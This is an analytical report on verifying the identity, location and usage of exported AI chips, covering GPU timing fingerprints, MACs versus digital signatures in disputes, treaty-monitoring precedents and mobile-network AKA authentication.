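Suppose a chip has only three multiprocessors, and their requests take 100, 103 and 106 clock cycles to reach the counter. The seed delays the requests by 5, 0 and 1 cycles, so they arrive at 105, 103 and 107 cycles, and the multiprocessors read 1, 0 and 2. On another chip of the same design, the requests take 100, 106 and 103 cycles. With the same seed, they arrive at 105, 106 and 104 cycles, and the multiprocessors read 1, 2 and 0. The distance between the two fingerprints is the sum of their differences, 0 + 2 + 2 = 4.

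The real program runs many rounds and joins the results into one long fingerprint. Tee and Happel refined it by trial and error, because Nvidia keeps the inner workings of its GPUs secret. They rented 24 H200s through the cloud marketplace vast.ai and, for each of two seeds, ran the program ten times on each GPU. Each run took about 2.9 seconds. They registered the fingerprints from eight of the ten runs and used the other two as tests. For 98.8% of the test fingerprints, the closest registered fingerprint came from the same GPU. Using the better match from two test runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.5% to 100%. In a separate test with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

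Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015), in *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, found usable PUFs in the shared memory of Nvidia GPUs. Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2022), in *DRAWNAPART*, told identical GPUs apart from inside a web browser by timing small drawing tasks. When they swapped the processors of two computers, the fingerprint moved with the processor. DRAWNAPART's accuracy in Chrome fell slightly over a 24-day test. Laor and Oren, in *LockedApart*, replaced the timer with a race between threads, which was faster and more accurate on six identical computers. Tee and Happel refined a race from Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz (2025), who could pick the right device out of 500 about 70% of the time in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting*. The browser studies were all about websites that track their visitors, who may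 want to hide a device's identity but have little reason to fake another's.

### Latency maps of rented GPUs

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measure how long each multiprocessor takes to read from different regions of memory. They test one multiprocessor at a time to avoid interference, and the reads bypass each one's private cache. The result is a table of delays with a row for each multiprocessor and a column for each region.

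This map was stable. Alpay and Alpay kept an RTX 5090, a consumer card, under full load for six hours at a median temperature of 62 °C and measured it once a minute. The typical delay varied by 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025%. The test was too short to show any effect of ageing.

Alpay and Alpay then tested whether the map could distinguish the RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card. A simple classifier assigned all 358 multiprocessors to the correct card. But the cards are different models, with 170 and 188 multiprocessors respectively, so a verifier could tell them apart just by counting. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that their experiment does not distinguish two chips of the same model and refer to earlier work for that.

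| Study | Compared | Correct | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laor and colleagues | 10 computers with the same Nvidia GTX 1650 | 95.8% | 10% |
| Hohentanner and colleagues | 500 devices | 70% | 0.2% |
| Tee and Happel, one run | 24 H200s | 98.8% | 4.2% |
| Tee and Happel, better of two runs | 24 H200s | 100% | 4.2% |
| Alpay and Alpay | One RTX 5090 and one RTX PRO 6000 | 100% | About 50% |

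The latency map is better evidence of a GPU's model than of its individual identity. Alpay and Alpay used a variant of the probe that reads memory directly and found that an H200's multiprocessors fall into two groups of 66, and that reading from the other group's half of the memory system takes 31 extra cycles. A B200 splits into two groups of 74, while the older V100 shows no split. A customer who pays for a B200 could use these differences to check that the provider has not substituted a cheaper GPU.

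### Recognition without authentication

These experiments test identification, or working out which of several known chips produced an honest measurement. A governance scheme needs authentication, which means the verifier must be confident that nobody could have produced the answer in time without the chip.

Tee and Happel's test always picks the closest match among the 24 registered GPUs, even if the response comes from an unregistered GPU or a program that makes up numbers. To reject impostors, the verifier must set a maximum distance for accepting a match. Fingerprints from the same GPU occasionally differ a lot, so a strict limit would reject some genuine chips, but loosening it would make forgery easier. Accepting the better of two runs also gives a forger two tries.

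Simulation is the more serious threat. In the three-multiprocessor example, anyone who knows the three journey times can compute the answer to every seed without having the chip. A real GPU is much more complicated, because its requests also interfere with one another. But Tee and Happel have published their code, and at 2.9 seconds a run the owner could collect nearly 30,000 fingerprints a day to build a simulation from. The owner could also use Alpay and Alpay's probe to measure the delays directly. The lockdown protocols that protect some strong PUFs would not help, because the race uses ordinary instructions that any program can run. The simulation would only have to match the register about as closely as the chip's own repeated runs do.

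These experiments don't show whether such a simulation would work. Tee and Happel list this as an open problem and expect that testing it would take several rounds of attack and redesign, preferably with inside knowledge of the GPUs. As a further defence, they suggest developing many fingerprinting programs and keeping some secret until needed. But the verifier could use a secret program only on chips it had measured with that program before sale, and the owner would see the program the first time it ran.

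Alpay and Alpay's study assumes that a cloud provider might cheat and that the tenant renting the GPU runs the probe to catch it. Under export controls, the suspect is instead the owner, who controls the machine on which the probe runs. The owner could save the latency map and resend it whenever asked. Alpay and Alpay's certificate contains hashes of the code, settings and measurements, which would reveal later changes to the data but not that the owner had made up the original data.

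They also suggest using their method to enforce restrictions on where chips may run. In one test, 169 measuring stations around the world placed a rented B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and rejected 11 false locations. However, the stations timed replies from the host server rather than the GPU. Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint rules out a proxy in an approved country because the proxy cannot reproduce the registered map, but an owner who had saved the map could give the proxy a copy. Alpay and Alpay describe the certificate as a check on cooperative hosts and do not claim that it is tamper-proof.

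In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) assume that both the host and the GPU may be dishonest, which is closer to the situation in export control. A verifier sends the GPU puzzles, such as large matrix multiplications, and times the answers to estimate how busy it is. The verifier can check the answers without having measured that GPU beforehand, but any GPU that is fast enough can solve the puzzles, so the method gives evidence about how much computing power is free, not which chip supplies it. Monfared and colleagues present their measurements as rough indicators, not proofs.

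### How much distance a 1% variation can hide

Even a fingerprint that nobody could simulate would have trouble proving a location. The verifier times the whole exchange, so the response time includes the 2.9 seconds that the program takes as well as the journey there and back. If the running time varies by 1%, this adds an uncertainty of

2.9 seconds × 1% = 29 milliseconds.

Light travels through optical fibre at roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so in 29 milliseconds it can travel 2,900 kilometres and back. A smuggler could move a GPU from Kuala Lumpur to Guangzhou, about 2,550 kilometres away in a straight line, and the extra delay could be mistaken for normal variation.

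This calculation assumes a variation of 1%; Tee and Happel do not report how much their program's running time varies. One per cent is plausible, though. *PRISM* (2025), a study of large training clusters, reports that the time one GPU took to run small test programs varied by between 0.98% and 6.46% over a thousand repetitions, largely because GPUs keep adjusting their clock frequency. At 6.46%, the uncertainty would be 187 milliseconds, which corresponds to 18,700 kilometres, nearly halfway around the world.

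The verifier could average 100 independent runs to cut the random uncertainty from 29 milliseconds to 2.9 milliseconds, or 290 kilometres of fibre, but the check would then take almost five minutes and use 100 seeds if each run needs a new one. Averaging does not help against an owner who makes every run faster. Tee and Happel point out that overclocking (running the chip above its normal clock speed) could gain enough time to hide a move. An owner who cut the running time by 5% would gain 145 milliseconds, enough for 14,500 kilometres of fibre.

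A shorter program would help with both problems. If it took a tenth of a second, a 1% variation in running time would hide only 100 kilometres of distance. But Tee and Happel use repeated rounds to get a clear signal, so a shorter program might not distinguish the GPUs as well.

### Twelve hours of measurement per chip

Single-use seeds also make enrolment slow. Suppose the verifier wants to check each chip once a day for five years and registers eight runs per seed, as in the experiment. By arithmetic, the maker must spend

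5 × 365 seeds × 8 runs × 2.9 seconds = 42,340 seconds

on each chip before selling it, or about 12 hours. For a fleet of a million chips, this comes to roughly 1,340 years of GPU time. Hourly checks would take 24 times as long, nearly 12 days per chip. If the maker, the exporting government and an international body each wanted a separate list for daily checks, enrolment would take about 35 hours per chip. The strong PUF in the earlier example needed only 22 seconds.

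The 12 hours might not be enough. Tee and Happel say that a larger number of GPUs would probably require more fingerprints at both registration and verification. They compared 24 GPUs, which form 276 pairs, whereas a million GPUs form about 500 billion pairs, any of which might have similar fingerprints by chance. They have not yet established whether fingerprints stay the same as a GPU ages, after transport or a power cycle, or when the temperature changes. If fingerprints change with temperature, they suggest correcting for the change or registering each chip under several conditions. Registering at three temperatures would triple the time.

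The program runs on existing GPUs without new hardware, but someone must first record each chip's true fingerprint. This is difficult for chips that are already abroad, because an owner who controls the machine during registration can register a different chip or a simulation instead.

Unlike a MAC, a fingerprint also cannot authenticate a message, because the race produces only an answer to the seed. The chip could use a hash of its report as the seed, but the verifier can check only answers to seeds it registered before the sale, when the report did not yet exist. At best, fingerprints could therefore replace signatures in location checks, but not in usage reports or licences.

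These fingerprints look better suited to on-site inspections, which the Chip Security Act would also allow. An inspector could put a GPU into a trusted server and run the program, which would show whether it is the chip the maker registered or another with a copied serial number. Response time would no longer matter, and the owner could not answer from a different computer. The inspector could also reuse a few seeds, so enrolment would take minutes instead of hours. The owner might still have altered the GPU's firmware to return false results, and the fingerprint would have to survive years of use.

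## Why a verifier who holds the key can forge the evidence

A GPU fingerprint cannot authenticate a message, so usage reports need either a signature or a MAC. The verifier can check a report with either one, but the two differ when the verifier has to convince somebody else, for example in a dispute over whether an owner broke an export agreement.

### Integrity, authentication and non-repudiation

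The US National Academies use "integrity" to mean that the data received or retrieved are identical to what was originally sent or stored. Authentication means checking that the supposed sender is the real one. A correct MAC gives the verifier both, as long as nobody has stolen the key.

Non-repudiation is the property that the maker of a record cannot credibly deny it before a third party. Mukhortova and Afonin, in *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, compare ways for nuclear test-ban inspectors to protect their readings. They find that signatures provide all three properties, while HMAC lacks non-repudiation. The reason takes three steps:

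1. To check a MAC, a verifier needs the key *k*.
2. Anyone who has *k* can make a correct tag for any message.
3. So a correct tag shows a third party only that the chip or somebody else with the key made it.

The first premise does not hold if a sealed module does the checking, so that the verifier never sees *k*, or if the sender discloses *k* only after the message has arrived.

HMAC produces exactly one tag for each key and message, so a verifier who holds the chip's key can compute the same tag as the chip, bit for bit. No analysis of the tag, even with a quantum computer, can show which of them produced it.

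### A disputed training run

Suppose the exporting government accuses an owner of using 5,000 chips for a 60-day training run that the export agreement bans. If each chip averaged 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the run would have taken about 10²⁵ operations. As evidence, the government presents 7.2 million hourly usage reports from the chips, each with a correct MAC. The owner says the government fabricated the reports, and the international body has to decide.

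The body cannot check the tags without the keys. If the government hands over all 5,000, the body can send each chip a new nonce to confirm that the keys are genuine, and then check every report. But the government had the same keys all along, and a laptop that computes a million HMACs per second could have made all 7.2 million tags in about seven seconds, so the number of reports is not evidence that the chips made them.

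The tags would be correct whether the chips or the government made the reports. If the body considered these explanations equally likely before it checked the tags, it should still consider them equally likely afterwards. Correct tags rule out only a forger who never had the keys.

This is also a problem for an honest government, because a guilty owner can make the same denial. Even if an innocent owner's copies of the reports show that its chips were idle, the government could reply that the owner had extracted the keys and forged the reports.

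The body would have to look for other evidence, such as electricity bills or testimony from staff. It could also prepare for disputes by collecting a copy of every report as it passes through the owner's servers. A report the government invented later would have no matching copy, and a missing hour would show up as a gap. This needs no public-key cryptography, but the body must start collecting before the dispute.

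### Seismic sensors for a nuclear test ban

Treaty monitors faced this problem long before anyone proposed governing AI chips. To verify a ban on nuclear tests, the United States and the Soviet Union might each have placed seismometers on the other's territory. Omura's *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* describes such a sensor, designed by Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The host country wants to read the data in case the sensor is also being used to spy. The monitoring country wants to be sure that the host hasn't falsified the readings.

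A MAC cannot satisfy both the monitor and the host. If only the monitor has the key, the host can read the data but cannot check that the tag contains no hidden message, and the monitor can forge readings that show an explosion. If the host also has the key, it can forge readings that show no explosion after a real test. In the design Omura describes, a tamper-resistant module signs each block of data and sends it to both countries, and perhaps to a United Nations site. All recipients can check the signature, but the host cannot forge it.

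A signature alone does not prevent forgery, because whoever creates the private key can copy it. If the monitor loads the key into the sensor, the monitor can keep a copy and forge readings. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) describes a solution that Sandia took nearly two decades to reach. It chains together private authentication channels, one from each party. Each party has to trust only the part it contributed, and forging a reading undetected would require all of them to collude. No party has to keep any of the data secret from the others, and the parties can convince an outside arbiter that the data are authentic.

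The owner of AI chips can again claim that somebody forged the reports if the maker keeps copies of the chips' private keys, or if a government controls the root key and can certify a false chip key. Each chip could instead generate its own key pair, and the international body could record the public key before the chip leaves the factory.

Sandia's sensors for nuclear safeguards already generate their own keys. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, by Coram, Hymel and colleagues, describes several generations of a device that detects when somebody opens a container of nuclear material. The first used shared keys because its battery had to last for years and because simple electronics were easier for inspectors to check for hidden features. But people had to load each key by hand, so copies existed outside the device, where someone could steal them. The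 second generation switched to signatures to protect the keys rather than to convince an arbiter.

Multilateral treaties provide a more direct precedent. The Sandia report *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommends public-key authentication for monitoring by many countries. Draelos, in *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification*, describes a module built for this purpose using the US Digital Signature Standard. The standard's original algorithm, DSA, is also vulnerable to Shor's algorithm, so a treaty today would need a different signature scheme.

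### A bank and its customer

A British county court faced a comparable dispute in *Job v Halifax* (2009). The chip on a bank card holds a symmetric key that the bank can compute from its own master keys. When a customer withdraws cash, the chip uses this key to make a cryptogram that works like a MAC for the transaction. The bank is the verifier, and the court is the third party.

Alain Job denied making eight withdrawals totalling £2,100 from two cash machines near his home in 2006. Halifax said somebody had used his genuine card and PIN. The bank had deleted the cryptograms after 180 days, even though the dispute had already begun, so it relied on its transaction log. It also could not show the court the card's key, because its systems computed the key during each transaction without recording it, and recovering it would have required new software.

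Steven Murdoch, a security researcher at Cambridge who gave expert evidence for Job, listed other ways such a log could arise. For example, the bank could have issued two identical cards, its software could have wrongly recorded a successful check, or a criminal could have broken into the process that loads keys onto cards.

The judge found for the bank on the balance of probabilities. He gave weight to the absence of known attacks on this kind of transaction and to the circumstances, including that Job regularly used both machines and that the withdrawals stopped before he reported them. The judge added that the decision had no wider significance, and that another court might count the deletion of records against a bank. Mason, Job's barrister, maintains that the evidence suggests banks' systems are less secure than banks claim.

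A record can therefore persuade a court without non-repudiation if other evidence supports it. But Job blamed a criminal or a fault, and did not accuse Halifax of inventing the withdrawals. A bank has little to gain from framing one customer for £2,100, whereas a government may have strong reasons to accuse a rival. The bank's expert could also point to more than 300 million cards issued without a known breach of the keys, but a new scheme for monitoring chips would have no such track record.

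The two sides also disagreed about how much that record proved. Murdoch accepted that false records were probably rare among all transactions, but argued that their rarity was irrelevant once a customer had disputed a record, and that the court should compare the possible explanations for that record. The judge thought Murdoch himself had avoided the comparison. Murdoch's principle seems right, and the international body should follow it. Even if governments seldom invent evidence, the body still has to ask how likely it is that the government in question did, given its motives and what else is known about the training run.

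Whether MAC-protected reports are accepted as evidence also depends on the standard of proof. In the 1990s, prosecutors charged another Halifax customer, John Munden, with attempted fraud after he complained about withdrawals he said he had not made. The bank could not produce evidence for its claims, and a court eventually acquitted him. An international body that demanded proof close to the criminal standard might reject reports that a civil court would accept.

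Banks can also tolerate some mistakes. Murdoch and Anderson, in *Security Protocols and Evidence*, explain that chip and PIN was meant to control fraud rather than eliminate it. A bank can refund a customer and treat the loss as a cost of business, but a false accusation between rival states is much harder to put right.

### When somebody may have stolen the signing key

An owner can also deny a signature by claiming that the government stole the chip's private key. Coram and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary who obtained a device's private key could easily forge its messages. If theft is plausible, a signature might seem no better than a MAC.

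How much better signatures are as evidence depends on how likely it is that the government stole the signing keys. Suppose the international body initially considers it equally likely that the chips made the reports and that the government invented them, and assigns probability *q* to the government having the keys. The signatures are certain to be valid if the chips made the reports, but are valid only with probability *q* if the government invented them. The probability that reports with valid signatures are genuine is therefore 1/(1 + *q*).

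| Chance that the government has the keys | Chance that valid reports are genuine |
|---|---|
| 100% (any MAC that it can check itself) | 50% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 99% |

A government that verifies MACs already holds the key, so it can forge evidence without stealing anything. To forge signatures in the disputed training run, it would have to steal private keys from 5,000 separate chips or obtain copies from whoever made them. The more likely such theft is, the smaller the advantage of signatures over MACs.

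The owner could also cause doubt deliberately by extracting the chips' private keys and publishing them, since anyone could then have signed the reports. Reports that the international body received before the keys were published would still count, which is another reason for it to collect copies. The enclosure can also help prevent extraction. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) presents a design for Sandia's sensors in which the enclosure destroys the private key when it detects tampering.

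An owner whose chips use elliptic-curve signatures could also claim that the government forged them with a secret quantum computer. The claim only has to be credible, so these signatures could lose non-repudiation before such a machine exists. Outsiders will find the claim harder to dismiss if researchers withhold their best quantum circuits, as Babbush and colleagues did.

The risk also lasts longer than for location checks, because a usage report from 2027 might become evidence in 2037. Replacing the signature with a MAC would protect the report against quantum computers but would not make it convincing to a third party. The report needs either a quantum-resistant signature or a copy that the international body received before forgery was plausible.

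### Modules that can only check

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that holds keys and performs only certain operations with them. The government could keep the chips' MAC keys in a module that accepts a report and a tag, computes the correct tag internally, and returns only "valid" or "invalid". The government could then check reports without being able to forge them.

The module must not reveal anything about the correct tag, even through how long it takes to answer. Suppose it compares a 32-byte tag one byte at a time and stops at the first mismatch. A correct first byte makes it take slightly longer to answer, so an official could try all 256 values for that byte, keep the one with the slowest answer and move on to the next byte. The official could forge a tag this way in at most 32 × 256 = 8,192 tries, compared with about 2²⁵⁶ by blind guessing. A careful designer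 prevents this by making every comparison take the same time.

Licences and usage reports need separate keys. To issue a licence with a MAC, the authority must make a tag, so its licence module must be able to make tags as well as check them. If that module used the same key as the usage reports and accepted any message, an official could submit an invented report and receive a correct tag.

Even a perfect module does not settle the dispute by itself. The keys existed outside the module before they went into it, so the international body has to believe that nobody kept copies. The body also has to believe that the module contains only the approved circuits and software, and that its verdict is authentic. A module that sends its verdict over a network would normally sign it, so the scheme would again need a signature.

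Still, a few modules are easier to inspect than a million chips. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014) describes the Red Box, a device for monitoring nuclear warheads that combines secret-key and public-key cryptography. It checks that data come from genuine monitoring equipment, signs them and passes them to the host country. The host can review the data and remove sensitive parts before forwarding them, and the monitor can still have confidence in what remains.

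A data centre could use a similar box to check MACs from its chips and sign the results with a quantum-resistant scheme. The chips would not need new signature hardware, and outsiders could check the box's signatures. But anyone who broke into the box could forge reports from every chip it served, so the owner and the government would both want to inspect it.

### When deniability protects the owner

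A chip owner may prefer reports that nobody can prove genuine. Usage reports could reveal when a company started training a model or how many chips it used. If somebody leaks the government's database, a competitor can check signed reports with the chips' public keys but cannot check MAC-protected ones, so the owner can plausibly say that those are false.

Off-the-record messaging, a protocol for private chat, deliberately provides this kind of deniability. Two people authenticate their messages with a shared MAC key, so each knows what the other wrote but neither can prove it cryptographically to anyone else. The protocol also publishes MAC keys after their last use, so anyone could have forged tags for an old conversation.

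Deniability can protect inspectors too. Mukhortova and Afonin suggest "designated verifier" signatures, which convince only the people the signer chooses, so an inspected party cannot use an inspector's signature for blackmail. A version with several designated verifiers could let both the treaty organisation and the inspected party check the data.

Deniability gives chip owners only modest protection, because people often believe leaked documents that have no cryptographic proof, and the court in Job's case accepted an ordinary transaction log. Reporting fewer sensitive details would protect owners more reliably. Deniability also helps guilty owners escape blame and deprives innocent owners of evidence. An owner with signed reports showing idle chips could answer a false accusation, provided the meter was trustworthy.

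### Which governance functions need non-repudiation

A MAC is enough when the verifier doesn't need to prove the result to anyone else, as long as the key is secret. This applies to a chip checking a usage licence, a maker checking its own fleet, or a government using location checks to decide where to send inspectors. If the inspectors then find that chips are missing, the government can use that physical evidence to support its case.

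Licences can still cause disputes later. An owner accused of an unauthorised training run may want to prove that the authority permitted it. A signed licence serves as that proof. With a MAC, the authority could deny issuing the licence and accuse the owner of extracting the key to forge it.

| Function | Who has to believe the message | Is a MAC enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a chip with a licence | The chip | Yes |
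| Checking the maker's own fleet | The maker | Yes |
| Choosing sites to inspect | The inspecting government | Yes |
| Proving that a licence permitted a run | A court or international body | No |
| Penalising an owner for its usage reports | A court, if the owner appeals | Only with other strong evidence |
| Showing compliance with a treaty | Rival states | No |

Mukhortova and Afonin recommend a similar division for test-ban inspections, with HMAC for large volumes of routine data and signatures for critical evidence. For AI chips, it may be hard to predict which data will be critical, because the hourly reports from the 5,000 chips would have looked routine until the government made its accusation. Each chip could instead send its hourly reports with MACs and sign a single hash of all 24 at the end of each day. The 60-day run would then need 300,000 signatures instead of 7.2 million, and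 the international body could check any report against the signed hash for that day.

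## How mobile networks authenticate billions of SIM cards with shared keys

A verifier that checks MACs normally holds the key, so it can also forge them. Mobile networks separate these two abilities. When a traveller switches on a phone abroad, a foreign operator has to recognise the SIM card without having the card's key. It does this through a procedure called authentication and key agreement (AKA), defined by 3GPP, the body that writes the standards for mobile networks. With billions of cards in use, AKA is the largest working example of authentication with shared secrets.

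### The card and the authentication centre

A SIM card is a small tamper-resistant computer with its own secret key *K*, which is 128 or 256 bits long under the 3GPP standards. The subscriber's home operator keeps a copy of this pre-shared key in the key database of its authentication centre, a protected server that computes with the keys and sends out only the results. *GSMA Post Quantum Teleco Network* (Turkington, 2025), a presentation for the industry association GSMA, describes the keys as symmetric and stored in the SIM and the network. For 100 million subscribers, 128-bit keys take up 1.6 gigabytes.

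To prepare one check, the home operator picks a random 128-bit challenge, RAND, and takes the next value of a 48-bit counter, SQN. It then computes five values with five functions, *f*1 to *f*5. Operators can choose these functions, and a common set is built from the block cipher AES.

| Value | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| MAC-A | *f*1(*K*, SQN ‖ RAND ‖ AMF) | Proves that the challenge comes from the home operator |
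| XRES | *f*2(*K*, RAND) | The answer that the SIM should give |
| CK | *f*3(*K*, RAND) | Encrypts the phone's traffic |
| IK | *f*4(*K*, RAND) | Protects messages from alteration |
| AK | *f*5(*K*, RAND) | Hides the counter |

AMF is a short field for the operator's instructions to the card. The operator combines the counter, this field and MAC-A into an authentication token:

AUTN = (SQN ⊕ AK) ‖ AMF ‖ MAC-A.

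In a 3G network, the exchange goes like this:

1. The phone tells the visited network who the subscriber is, and the visited network asks the home operator for help.
2. The home operator sends RAND, AUTN, XRES, CK and IK. Together these form an authentication vector.
3. The visited network passes RAND and AUTN to the phone and keeps the rest.
4. The SIM computes AK from RAND and uses it to uncover SQN. It then computes MAC-A itself and compares it with the one in AUTN.
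5. If MAC-A is correct and SQN is new, the SIM computes its answer, RES = *f*2(*K*, RAND), and its own copies of CK and IK.
6. The phone sends back RES. The visited network accepts the subscriber if RES equals XRES, and both sides start using CK and IK.

The counter prevents an attacker from replaying an old challenge. Suppose the SIM has just accepted challenge number 1,042. If a fake base station later repeats the same RAND and AUTN, the SIM recovers 1,042 again and rejects the challenge because the number has not increased. The SIM's and home operator's counters can fall out of sync, for example if a vector never reaches the phone. 3GPP specifies that the SIM then returns a resynchronisation token, which lets the home operator correct its counter. VRASED protects against false requests in much the same way, using authenticated challenges whose numbers must rise.

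4G keeps this exchange, but the home operator replaces CK and IK with a single key that also depends on the visited network's identity.

### How a visited network checks a card without its key

The visited network only has to compare two numbers, so it needs neither *K* nor the functions. The home operator can send it an ordered list of vectors at once, each valid for one authentication, so the visited network doesn't have to contact the home operator every time.

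In 3G and 4G, the visited network has the expected response (XRES) before the phone answers. A dishonest operator could therefore claim that a subscriber had used its network when the phone was somewhere else, and the home operator could not tell that the claim was false. 5G makes this fraud harder by not giving the visited network XRES in advance.

The phone and the home operator first compute a longer answer, *R*, from RES, RAND, the session keys and the visited network's name. The home operator keeps *R* and, by the formula that 3GPP prescribes, sends the visited network only

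*h* = the last 128 bits of SHA-256(RAND ‖ *R*).

The phone returns *R*, and the visited network hashes it with SHA-256, a standard hash function, and compares the result with *h*. The visited network then forwards *R* to the home operator, which compares it with its own copy. The visited network could not have worked out *R* from *h*, so if the two copies match, the home operator knows that the SIM has answered. The home operator also supplies an "anchor key", from which the phone and the visited network derive the keys for their traffic. This key also depends on the visited network's name, so a vector for one network is useless in another.

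### Authentication vectors for AI chips

A chip manufacturer could take the home operator's role and keep one key per chip. A regulator would take the visited network's role and never hold a chip's key. For each check, it would receive a vector containing a challenge, a token and the hash of the expected answer. Each vector would take 48 bytes, so hourly checks of a million chips for 30 days would need about 35 gigabytes. The manufacturer could compute the next month's vectors from the keys it already has, whereas a verifier that runs out of challenge-response pairs for a strong PUF has to collect more from the chip itself.

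This would suit location checks particularly well. The landmark servers have to be near the chips, so they would be in many countries and sometimes in buildings the regulator does not control. A thief who broke into one would find no keys and, if the answers were hashed, nothing that would let them impersonate a chip.

The server would still have to keep its unused vectors secret. An owner who obtained next week's challenges and tokens could feed them to a chip in China, record the answers and load them onto a cheap computer in Malaysia. The chip would answer because the tokens are genuine and the counter values are new. The server could prevent this by adding a fresh nonce of its own, but it would then need a session key to check the answer, because the manufacturer could not have prepared that answer in advance.

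Usage reports have the same difficulty. Nobody can compute the hash of a report in advance, so the manufacturer would have to give the regulator a session key for checking a MAC over the report. The regulator could then use that key to forge reports of the chip's workload for that session, even though vectors prevent it from faking the chip's presence.

Hashed answers could also help in a dispute over where a chip was. If the regulator gives an international body a copy of *h* before a check, the regulator can later produce *R*, and the body can confirm that it matches *h*. The regulator could not have computed *R*, so it must have come from the chip or someone with the chip's key. An ordinary MAC cannot provide this evidence.

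Several verifiers could receive separate vectors for the same chip, but the chip would need a separate counter for each verifier. With a single counter, the chip would reject the international body's unused number 1,500 once the regulator had used number 2,000.

In all these cases the regulator depends on the manufacturer. The manufacturer can compute the answer to any challenge, so it could help an owner cheat. It could also supply vectors for a key that is in another machine, or stop supplying vectors altogether. An inspector could detect a wrong key by putting the chip into a trusted computer and testing it with a few unused vectors, but this test would not reveal that the manufacturer had given the owner a second copy of the right key.

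### What is different about a smuggled chip

Subscribers usually want the network to recognise them, because a phone that fails authentication has no service. Some people have cloned SIM cards to make calls at another subscriber's expense, but most subscribers have no reason to attack their own card. A GPU that needs no usage licence works whether or not it authenticates to the regulator, so the owner of a smuggled one might prefer that it never respond to an authentication request, or that another machine respond in its place.

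A SIM card is also removable. The card computes RES and passes it to the phone, so the network can verify which subscription is present but not which phone is using it. This makes it easy to switch phones, but it would be a serious flaw in a GPU, because a smuggler could leave the part with the key in Malaysia and send the rest to China. A manufacturer that put the key in a separate security chip on the circuit board would run this risk, unless the GPU could not work without that specific chip. Putting the key on the same piece of silicon as the computing circuits avoids the problem.

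Operators can replace removable cards if their keys leak, as SK Telecom offered to do for its subscribers after a breach in 2025. Each new card has a new key, which makes the old key useless. Nobody can replace the key in a GPU's silicon, and replacing the whole GPU costs tens of thousands of dollars. The manufacturer could put several spare keys in each chip and store its copies of them separately, but it would have to do this before selling the chip.

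Commercial incentives also discourage a home operator from issuing vectors for people who aren't its customers, because it pays for its subscribers' roaming and the false vectors would cost it money. If two operators disagree about a bill, they can go to court over their contract. A chip manufacturer, by contrast, might gain a sale by helping to make a chip appear to be in a permitted country. CSET called for independent location servers because of this conflict of interest. Rival governments may have no court that both accept. AKA shows that a verifier can work without holding the shared keys, but it doesn't give these governments an issuer they both trust.

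### Where shared keys were not enough

The mobile industry has added public-key cryptography in places where shared keys did not work well. One is the first step of AKA, in which the phone identifies the subscriber. Older networks sometimes let phones send this identity unencrypted, so anyone with a suitable radio receiver could track the phones. Encrypting it with *K* would be circular, because the operator doesn't know which *K* to use until it knows who the subscriber is. An operator with 100 million subscribers could try every key, but at a million attempts per second this could take 100 seconds for a single phone.

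In 5G, the phone instead encrypts the identity with the home operator's public key. This uses elliptic curves, so a quantum computer that recovered the operator's private key could reveal the identities in old recordings as well as new messages. In a draft study of possible replacements, 3GPP (2026) reviews several that return to symmetric cryptography:

- The phone could send a pseudonym, computed as an HMAC over a random value and a counter with *K*. The operator would calculate the likely pseudonyms in advance and look up the one it received. Both sides would have to agree on the current random value, and recovering from a mismatch would add complexity.
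- The operator could give the phone a list of encrypted identifiers and delete each one after use. If the phone missed an update, it would have a different list from the operator.
- The operator could encrypt the identity with a secret key that it never shares with phones, and the phone would store the result and send it back at the next registration. Even an outdated version would still work. But anyone listening could track the phone until it received a new version, and a new phone would need one before it first connected.

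The other option is ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant public-key method that NIST, the US standards agency, approved in 2024. It makes the first message longer, which can be a problem on a radio link with little capacity. According to the draft, 3GPP foresaw this when it designed 5G and allowed up to 3,000 bytes for the concealed identity. *Migrating telecom to quantum-resistant cryptography on a global scale* (Mattsson, Thormarker and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of the ML-KEM-768 ciphertext as 1,088 bytes, which fits easily within that limit.

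AI chips need this protection less. A GPU in a declared data centre can send its serial number openly, and the verifier can use it to look up the right key.

The eSIM is a more important warning because operators use public-key cryptography to deliver its shared key. With a traditional SIM, the factory puts *K* into the card and the operator gets its copy before the subscriber uses it. An eSIM is built into the phone, and the subscriber downloads the operator's software and key later, often over the internet. The card and the operator share no secret at that point, so they use certificates and public-key cryptography to set up an encrypted connection. Thales, which sells SIM technology, warns in *The Quantum Clock is ticking* that attackers who obtained subscriber keys by breaking this encryption could also decrypt conversations they had recorded earlier.

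The same could happen to AI chips. If a manufacturer sent its key database to a regulator over a connection protected by elliptic curves, someone who recorded the transfer could later recover every key with a quantum computer. The attacker would not have to break HMAC, which would still be quantum-resistant. The manufacturer could prevent this by delivering the database by hand or using a quantum-resistant connection. A regulator that joined the scheme after the chips had left the factory would face the eSIM's problem if it wanted its own key in each chip, so it would be easier to ask the manufacturer for authentication vectors.

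### What the industry is changing for quantum computers

AKA itself needs little change to withstand quantum computers. Mattsson and colleagues at the equipment maker Ericsson expect the 128-bit symmetric cryptography in 5G and earlier networks to remain secure against them. They think 6G will probably use 256-bit algorithms on the radio link, but for performance reasons.

The public-key parts are harder to replace. The 3GPP study was still an unapproved draft in February 2026, with many open questions about how to conceal identities. According to the draft, 3GPP was expected to freeze its next set of specifications, Release 20, in mid-2027 and complete Release 21 no earlier than early 2029. That leaves little time, because many governments want the most important systems to have changed by 2030. Mattsson and colleagues expect 5G to get quantum-resistant options through updates and 6G to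 have them from the start, around 2030.

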